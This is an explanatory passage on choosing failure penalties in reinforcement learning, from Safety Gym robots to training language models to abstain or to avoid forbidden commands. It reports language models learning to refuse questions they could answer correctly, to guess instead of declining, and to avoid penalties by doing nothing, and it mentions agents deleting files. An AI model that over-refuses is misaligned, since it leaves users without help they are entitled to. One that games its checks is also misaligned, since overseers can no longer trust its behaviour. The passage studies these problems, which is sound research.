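The main test was PointGoal1-Hard, a modified Safety Gym task in which a simple robot drives to a goal among hazards. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it, after which the goal moves. Hitting a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues added their learned penalty to TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They compared it with plain TRPO, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO. They set the cost limit to zero for the last two and trained each method ten times.

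All three comparison methods earned high returns but often hit hazards. Their episodes were short because they took risky routes to collect reward quickly. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, and the robot still learned to reach the goal. Returns were lower than with the other methods, which the researchers attribute to the reward for moving towards the goal. They describe the resulting policies as very risk-averse.

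Plain TRPO had a fixed penalty of 1 in this test, and the experiment didn't include a larger fixed penalty, so the improvement may come from the size of the penalty rather than from learning it. In the original version of the task, where the episode continues after a collision, the learned penalty still led to fewer violations than the other methods, but the agent struggled to earn reward.

In the 2026 version of the work, Nangue Tasse and colleagues again report safe policies in high-dimensional control tasks and emphasise that the method adds no new settings to tune.

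### Penalties of 1 and 1,000

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares its own method with soft actor-critic trained with a fixed penalty of either 1 or 1,000 for each step outside a safe region. The paper's method changes each action as little as possible while ensuring that a backup policy can still return the system to a region known to be safe. It requires a model of how the system moves.

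In one task, a simulated vehicle follows a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. In the other, a quadrotor flies a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross. The researchers trained each method ten times and tested each trained agent on 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
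|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The reward explains why a penalty of 1 failed in the vehicle task. At the widest point, a vehicle that stays at the limit is 0.7 metres from the path and loses about 7.6 in reward per step because of that distance. The penalty for leaving the safe region is only 1 per step, so even an optimal policy would leave it.

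A penalty of 1,000 kept the vehicle safe in every test, but the sideways error was twice as large as with Yun and colleagues' method, and the errors in speed and direction were also larger. Training with the large penalty therefore missed a safe policy with a higher return. One likely reason is that soft actor-critic tries varied actions during training. Near the limit, a small random movement can trigger the penalty, so the agent learns to stay well within the limit.

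Even so, the large penalty did not ruin training, and it produced much safer agents than either constrained method, although both methods had a cost limit of zero. The researchers tested no values between 1 and 1,000, so we don't know whether a penalty of 10 or 100 would have kept the vehicle safe with a smaller error. They also used regular tests to choose one saved version of each agent, so the table doesn't show how stable training was.

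### When a language model writes the reward

Designers can now ask a language model to write the whole training environment, including the penalties. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five simulated robot tasks. For the Humanoid task, the instruction was to make the robot walk forward without falling. Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote code that ran in nine of ten attempts, but none produced a robot that met the success criteria. The results for the Ant task were the same.

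One of the Humanoid rewards shows a likely cause. For a forward speed of v, it gives

3.5 · tanh(v) · (uprightness) · (heading).

The reward function gives as much as 1.0 for being upright, 0.8 for facing the right way and 0.5 for body height. It subtracts penalties for hopping, vertical movement and a low body, and another 8 if the episode ends early.

If uprightness and heading range from 0 to 1, a robot that stands still earns 2.3 per step. A skilled robot that walks at 1 metre per second earns about 5.0, so the optimal policy may well be to walk. But a beginner moving at the same speed with uprightness and heading at 0.5 earns only 2.1, even before the penalties, which is less than it would earn by standing still.

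Je-Gal and colleagues conclude that the large instability penalties dominate a movement reward already weakened by the multiplication. In this example, the multiplication causes much of the problem. If the reward for speed were a separate term, the same beginner would earn about 4.1 before penalties and would have a reason to keep moving. Their system, which writes and checks the parts of the task in order, used a separate term for speed in its successful Humanoid reward. The system produced successful robots in four of ten attempts for Humanoid and nine of ten for Ant.

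Another environment, written by OpenAI's Codex, defined failure too broadly. It ended the episode if any part of the robot other than its feet touched something with a force above 10 newtons, roughly the weight of one kilogram. A robot that steadied itself with a hand would fail just like one that fell over.

The researchers identified these faults by reading the rewards and did not retrain the robots without the penalties, so the experiments don't show how many of the failures the penalties caused. Their own system also ran on a different language model, GPT-5.2, and newer models may write better rewards.

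### Tuning the penalty by trial and error

Designers usually find a workable penalty by trying several and keeping the one that produces the best agent. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92 per cent of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then tested how well reward functions designed this way carry over to other training settings.

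In their task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 of these reward functions, ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task, and repeated this with other settings.

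The rankings had little in common. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the rankings under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, and those under two different learning rates had a correlation of 0.11. In a comparison of four algorithms on 107 rewards, five of the six pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth had 0.25.

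One reward function gave 0.1 on each step when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 on every other step. Agents trained with it scored about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for this task. The final rewards of 53 per cent of them made the wrong policy optimal in at least one layout of the grid. Most had judged how good each state was on its own, without considering how rewards add up. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the optimal policy was to keep drinking forever.

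Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. For example, one person tried rewards of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, but submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100. With DDQN, a standard algorithm, the first set scored 138,092 and the second scored 1,031. The second set is roughly 100 times as large, but its proportions also differ, so scale may not be the only cause.

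This evidence comes from one gridworld without a failure set, so it only suggests what happens when designers tune a failure penalty. A penalty that works well with one algorithm may fail with another, even if it is above the threshold. The threshold depends on the task, the rewards and the discount factor, but not on the learning rate. A designer can therefore estimate the threshold first, then use trial runs to test whether the agent can learn with a penalty of that size.

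Trial runs may also fail to find a good penalty size. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, from the experiment-tracking software company Weights & Biases, describes agents trained on SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles with fragile patterns of living cells, and penalized for disturbing patterns unnecessarily. In a task that required removing certain patterns, the penalty's size made little difference while it was small. Performance dropped quickly above about 0.35, and side effects fell to nearly zero only once performance had dropped. At penalties in between, the agents were neither safe nor effective. In a harder task that required creating patterns, every trained agent scored worse than one that did nothing.

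### Raising the penalty gradually

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it, which lets an agent practise while mistakes are penalised lightly. The learned Minmax penalty similarly starts at zero and grows as the range of the agent's estimates widens. But none of the experiments above compares a gradual increase with a fixed penalty of the same final size.

Raising the penalty gradually also doesn't remove the noise. If the robot with one route to the dock starts with a penalty of 100 and ends with 10,000, a late fall still lowers its estimate by about 1,000. The schedule helps if the robot has learned to fall less often by then, or if the designer also lowers the learning rate. If an agent learns from stored experience, the designer should store whether each step was a failure and recalculate its reward with the current penalty. Otherwise the agent keeps learning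 from the old penalty.

### Rescaling and limiting large errors

Dividing every reward by 10,000 can keep the updates to a manageable size and doesn't change the optimal policy, but it also doesn't change the ratio of the failure penalty to the step penalty. A failure penalty of 10,000 becomes 1 and a step penalty of 1 becomes 0.0001, so an error of 0.01 in the network's estimate is as large as the total penalty for 100 steps.

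Shrinking the penalty but not the other rewards changes the task. If the warehouse robot's software limits every reward to between −1 and 1, a penalty of 25 becomes 1, and driving off the ledge is again the best plan.

Some training methods limit the effect of large errors instead. The Huber loss, for example, treats small errors like squared error but caps the influence of errors above a set size. This makes training more stable, but it can make the estimate much less sensitive to rare failures. For the robot that falls once in 1,000 deliveries with a penalty of 10,000, squared error gives the correct estimate of −30, while the Huber loss with a limit of 1 gives about −20.001, which leaves out almost all of the expected penalty. Yun and colleagues use this loss safely when they train their backup policy, because all the values there lie between 0 and 1.

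### Starting from a competent policy

Starting from a policy that can already do the task makes learning easier, because the agent fails less often and receives fewer misleading penalties, but it doesn't make up for a penalty that is too small. To avoid poor early exploration, Yun and colleagues trained both penalized quadrotor agents starting from a policy that could already follow the loop but had learned without any safety requirement. With a penalty of 1, the final agents still crossed the ceiling in about half the tests.

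A cautious starting policy can also protect the agent during training. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) begin with a safe but inefficient policy, which might come from a simulator or earlier data. Their agent explores optimistically but uses a pessimistic prediction to decide when to return to the cautious policy. They prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning and converges to an optimal policy.

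### Penalising earlier signals

Penalising an early sign of failure reduces the penalty needed, as the shelf example showed, and gives the agent more frequent feedback. But a signal that reliably comes before failure is hard to find. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used a vision-language model, which interprets images, to add a cost for danger ahead. They trained simulated cars with a Lagrange multiplier on this cost. On a set of medium-difficulty roads kept out of training, the catastrophe rate fell from 41 to 26 per cent. The benefit did not carry over to the easy and hard sets. Tetteh and Fleming attribute the failure on the hard set to the way the multiplier adjusted, not to the warning signal.

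An early penalty can also discourage useful behaviour if it covers states from which the agent could recover, as in the Codex environment. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* avoids this by adding safety information, learned from the agent's own experience, to the agent's input instead of adding another penalty. The paper reports that this makes learning safer and more efficient. But the agent still has to gather that experience, so this doesn't prevent the first failures either.

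## Failure penalties in training language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model is the agent and the text it writes is its action. The reward often comes from a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs a test. Researchers have tried penalizing the model for giving a wrong answer when it could have written "I don't know", and for taking a forbidden action on the way to a result, such as running a command that deletes a database.

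### How large a penalty for a wrong answer?

Suppose a model receives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If it has a probability c of being right, answering is worth c − (1 − c)λ on average. That is more than 0 when

c > λ/(1 + λ).

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the designer sets λ/(1 + λ) equal to t, which gives

λ = t/(1 − t).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed this penalty.

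| Confidence needed to answer | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a confidence of 75 per cent, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a confidence of two thirds. The formula comes from setting the expected score for answering equal to the score for abstaining. With a penalty of 9, the two are equal when the model is wrong one time in ten.

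Without a penalty, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, which rewards guessing. They proposed the penalty for tests, not for training, and wanted the required confidence stated in each question. A model that is told the required confidence can adjust when it abstains, so one model could be the best at every level. If the penalty is unstated, a model that suits a penalty of 1 will answer too often for a penalty of 9.

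### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The test also measures guessing, as the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gives a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none.

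On the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (v1.1), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest guessing rates, at 4 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed 51 per cent of the time when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in September, compared with 92 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly. It must therefore answer about 12 per cent wrongly, so it gives a wrong answer instead of declining on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would score about −29, less than a model that declined every question. But Fable might decline more often if it were told about the larger penalty.

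A model can have a low guessing rate without having much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent. These tests also don't show which rewards the developers used in training.

### Comparing attempts within a group

Many recent methods for training language models are group-relative. They sample several attempts at the same prompt, score each one and subtract the group's average score to get each attempt's advantage. The standard version, GRPO, also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

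If all the attempts get the same score, each score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a reward that depends only on success, this happens whenever a task is so hard that every attempt fails or so easy that every attempt succeeds.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. Six are wrong and two say "I don't know".

| Reward for abstaining | Reward for a wrong answer | Advantage of abstaining | Advantage of a wrong answer |
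|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | −9 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

A separate reward for abstaining gives the model something to learn from this group. But raising the penalty from 1 to 9 has no effect on the advantages here, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, which also grows by a factor of nine. If the algorithm only subtracts the average, the higher penalty makes the advantages in this group nine times as large. When the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, the penalty's size matters only in groups that contain a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

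### Training with three rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. They used GRPO with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-level reward that gave −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows the results on CRAG for the Llama model, which could read documents retrieved for each question.

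| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-level reward produced half as many wrong answers as the two-level reward, but its share of correct answers was about 4 percentage points lower. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5 per cent of the time. The loss of correct answers was larger for the Qwen model without retrieved documents. Across four sets of questions, training cut its wrong answers from 61.4 to 12.9 per cent but lowered its correct answers from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent.

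Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a reward of a, answering is worthwhile when confidence exceeds (1 + a)/2. An abstention reward of 0.5 therefore requires 75 per cent confidence, the same as a penalty of 3 when abstaining earns 0. The last two columns of the table score the trained models with penalties of 1 and 3.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score, penalty of 1 | Net score, penalty of 3 |
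|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Whether a model abstains too much depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Wei and colleagues conclude that an abstention reward of 0 is best and that 0.5 encourages excessive abstention, but their score uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, which matches an abstention reward of 0. With a penalty of 3, the reward of 0.5 does best.

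These figures also provide a rough check of the confidence formula. Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points. If the two models differ only in which answers they withhold, 63 per cent of the withheld answers would have been correct, within the expected range of 50 to 75 per cent. For the change from −0.5 to 0, the same calculation gives 13 per cent, below the expected range of 25 to 50 per cent. The model trained with a reward of −0.5 apparently answered some questions on which abstaining would have earned more on average.

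Over-abstention is easier to recognise when a model stops doing something it did well before. R-Tuning, a comparison method, trains a model to copy the response "I don't know" for questions it never got right in 256 attempts. The Llama model solved 83 per cent of grade-school maths problems before R-Tuning on CRAG. Afterwards, it solved 2 per cent and abstained on 91 per cent. The model trained with three rewards solved 85 per cent and abstained on 3 per cent.

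### Adjusting the reward for abstaining

Other researchers vary the abstention reward by question or during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, sets a base reward for each question from the model's estimated chance of answering it. The algorithm lowers the reward for refusing if the model refuses too often, to −1 in severe cases, and raises it towards 1 if the model refuses too rarely. Like a Lagrange multiplier, the reward is adjusted during training instead of staying fixed.

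*TIAR* (2026) criticises the three-level reward for fixing the confidence threshold at 50 per cent. Its abstention reward is 1 if all of a group's answers are wrong, 0 if half are right and −1 if all are right. However, answering also earns 0 on average when half the answers are right, so the break-even point stays at 50 per cent. The change increases the difference in reward between answering and abstaining on either side of that point.

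In *Abstain-R1* (2026), the reward depends on whether the question has an answer. If it does, "I don't know" earns −1, a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer 1. If it doesn't, "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1 with a correct explanation of what is missing, and any other response earns 0. This discourages needless refusals, but it also makes guessing better than abstaining on every answerable question. Even when any answer the model gives would be wrong and it can't explain what is missing, guessing has the higher expected reward unless the probability that the question has no answer is more than 77 per cent.

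### Silencing a model that knows the answer

A penalty can also teach a model to abstain on questions it would answer correctly. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering every question lost reward on average. The model's first word determined whether it answered or refused.

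The researchers tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 100 per cent to below 1 per cent in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. Penalties on the hard questions had taught the model to avoid answering questions in general.

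Recovery is slow because the reward changes the model's preference for answering in proportion to a(1 − a), where a is the probability that it answers. At a = 0.001, this factor is 250 times smaller than at a = 0.5, because the model rarely produces an answer that could earn reward. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull shrinks by the same factor. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also went silent within ten steps. In a single run, it started answering again only after more than 6,000 steps.

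A designer who watches only the average reward can see steady improvement while the model is learning not to answer. The average starts below zero because the model answers too often, and rises towards zero as the model stops answering.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes the opposite error once answers become rare. If one of eight attempts is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's advantage is 2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty. If the penalty is 9 and the model is right 60 per cent of the time, an answer loses 3 on average, but the algorithm still makes answering more likely because right answers outnumber wrong ones. The confidence above which answering is reinforced has therefore fallen from 90 to 50 per cent.

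Che and colleagues point out that the penalty of 1 in *TruthRL* already corresponds to a threshold of 50 per cent, so this shift has no effect there. They also suggest that answering everything may not have lost reward on *TruthRL*'s training questions. This is plausible for the Llama model with retrieved documents, which started with more correct than wrong answers. But the Qwen model without documents went from a net score of −17.4 to 16.2 on CRAG, and it still answered about a third of the questions. So a negative starting score doesn't always lead a model to abstain on every question.

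Their remedy is to apply the penalty after training. The model always answers and reports a confidence c. It earns a reward for a correct answer, plus 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. This score is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. In use, the software withholds answers whose confidence is below t, and the designer can change t without retraining.

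The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the confidence score alone, a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence earns 1, while a model that is right 30 per cent of the time and reports 30 per cent earns only 0.79 on average. In three runs with both parts of the reward, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and its reported confidence also became more accurate. That confidence was read from the model's internal activations, so the runs did not test whether the model could state its confidence in words.

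### A threshold that moves during training

A model's skill also changes while it learns when to abstain. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school maths problems without dividing by the standard deviation. At the start, 70.1 per cent of the model's answers were correct, so answering every problem broke even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. With a penalty of about 2.9, the model kept answering in the only run. With a penalty of about 9, it answered at most 3 per cent of test problems at the end of both runs.

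The result at 2.9 is possible because, if an agent improves quickly enough, answering can become worthwhile before it gives up. The researchers tested this explanation on a different task, in which a model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. The model earned a guaranteed reward for claiming that the conclusion followed, even without a proof. Claiming that it didn't follow earned a larger reward, but only if a program accepted the supporting work. When the conclusion didn't follow, the model could bluff for the guaranteed reward or make an honest attempt that might earn nothing, which is the same kind of choice as abstaining or answering.

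A control version rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so improving did not increase the expected reward. Bottman and Oblomkov ran nine matched pairs of training runs in which bluffing initially had the higher average reward. Honest attempts persisted in five of the runs with the real checker and in none of the control runs.

They also tested a schedule similar to the gradually rising penalty that Knox and colleagues suggested for driving. They first trained one model for 200 steps, rewarding only work the checker accepted, which raised its success rate from 66 to 77 per cent. They then restored the reward for bluffing, with a ratio between the two rewards equivalent to a penalty of about 2.6. In three runs continued from this model, honesty stayed at or above 67 per cent over the next 160 steps. In three runs that used the same ratio from the start, honesty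 fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and ended between 20 and 47 per cent. This supports raising a penalty gradually, although the first three runs all began from the same model, which had already had 200 extra steps of training.

### Penalising forbidden actions

A reward for the final result doesn't discourage a model from breaking rules on the way. An assistant that phones a customer outside business hours may resolve a complaint sooner and so earn more reward. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) therefore adds a second signal for the actions that lead to the result.

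A rule checker examines each action together with the state just before it. It subtracts λ if the action breaks a rule, such as overwriting a file that the model hasn't read, and adds β if the action fulfils an obligation, such as reading the file first. The algorithm applies these amounts to the text of that action, so the model learns which step was at fault. It normalises this signal separately from the reward for the result before combining the two, because otherwise a rare penalty could have little influence beside the reward for success, or outweigh it.

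The separate penalty signal also lets the model learn from groups in which every attempt fails. Suppose four attempts to repair a program fail, and one of them deletes files. The reward for the result is 0 for all four, so the model learns nothing from it. The penalty lowers the score of the attempt that deleted files, so the model can learn to avoid the command it used, even though it has never repaired the program.

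Li and Shi tested the penalty on TerminalBench, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, five times with each reward.

| | Reward for the result only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80 per cent, and not because the model did less. The difference in success was within the variation between runs. But success was too low for the experiment to show whether the penalty would make a capable model worse at its task.

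The paper gives four design rules:

1. Penalise specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the reward for the result as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that follows the rule. Without the credit, the models learned more slowly and less reliably.
4. Make sure that the model sometimes follows the rule early in training, and that it can't easily game the check.

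A model needs early examples when it never tries the required action, because rewards can reinforce only actions that occur. In one task, the model had to read an access list and request permission before writing to a protected file. It never did this by itself, and every method based only on rewards had a success rate of zero. After the researchers added a single demonstration, the model succeeded on all the test tasks.

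To show the danger of a check that a model can game, Li and Shi replaced the rule checker with a language model that judged its own actions. This judge caught every violation but also flagged some permitted actions. Models trained with it averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. Models trained with the rule checker averaged 0.38 violations and completed the task 33 per cent of the time. Li and Shi call the rule checker decisive on every seed, but the reported spread in success rates exactly matches one run at 100 per cent and two at zero.

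### The inaction trap

The clearest test of a penalty on its own comes from Li and Shi, who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They compared five rewards, with three runs for each. One reward consisted only of a penalty for each step that caused an error. With this reward, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid the penalty by attempting nothing.

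The three rewards without a penalty, which gave credit for valid steps or for progress, avoided this collapse in every run. Adding a credit for progress to the penalty prevented the collapse in only one of three runs, which reached 100 per cent.

Adding a reward for success may not be enough either. When every attempt in a group fails, that reward is the same for all of them, so only the penalty distinguishes them and the attempts that do least score highest. A credit for useful actions can counter this. In tests on software repairs that an 8-billion-parameter model almost never completed, combining penalties and credits raised the model's productive actions from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Part of this increase was inevitable because the credit directly rewarded those actions, and the model still repaired almost nothing.

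The choice of rules also matters. In a simulation of airline customer service, general rules such as "confirm before calling" made the model avoid the risky calls altogether, and it fell into the trap within a few rounds of training. Rules from the airline's policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not cause this.

Most of these experiments used models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, on tasks that stand in for the phone calls and customer service that motivated the work. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an assistant for those jobs. The paper describes a test on a deployed agent as the most important next step.

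### Which threshold assumptions fail

The threshold theorems give the penalty above which an optimal agent avoids every avoidable failure. A language model can always avoid a wrong answer by writing "I don't know", so a penalty above this threshold would rule out every answer that might be wrong. Designers rarely want this, so they have to choose an acceptable error rate instead.

The theorems fit forbidden actions better. Suppose success is worth 1, there is no discounting, good actions earn no separate credit, and a checker penalises each violation immediately. Breaking a rule can then gain at most 1, so a penalty above 1 would stop an exactly optimal agent from breaking any rule it knows how to follow. This holds even when outcomes are random, because the penalty depends on the action and not its consequences.

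But exact optimality is the assumption that fails most clearly. Che and colleagues prove that if a model had a separate adjustable number for each question, and only a weak pull towards its original behaviour, the same training would lead it to answer the right questions. Real models use the same weights for all questions, which is how training on the hard questions stopped the model from answering the easy ones. Normalisation also means that the algorithm no longer maximises the expected reward that the designer wrote down. If it divides the rule checker's signal by that signal's spread, doubling every penalty and credit changes nothing. The designer can then adjust only the ratio between penalties and credits, and the weight of the whole signal.

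The theorems also assume a known failure set, whereas Li and Shi had to write their rules by hand. A penalty applies only to failures that its checker detects. In the airline task, a rule can detect a change that the airline doesn't permit, but not a permitted change that the customer didn't want. Models trained with such rules averaged a reward of 0.35, compared with 0.50 for models trained only on the final result.
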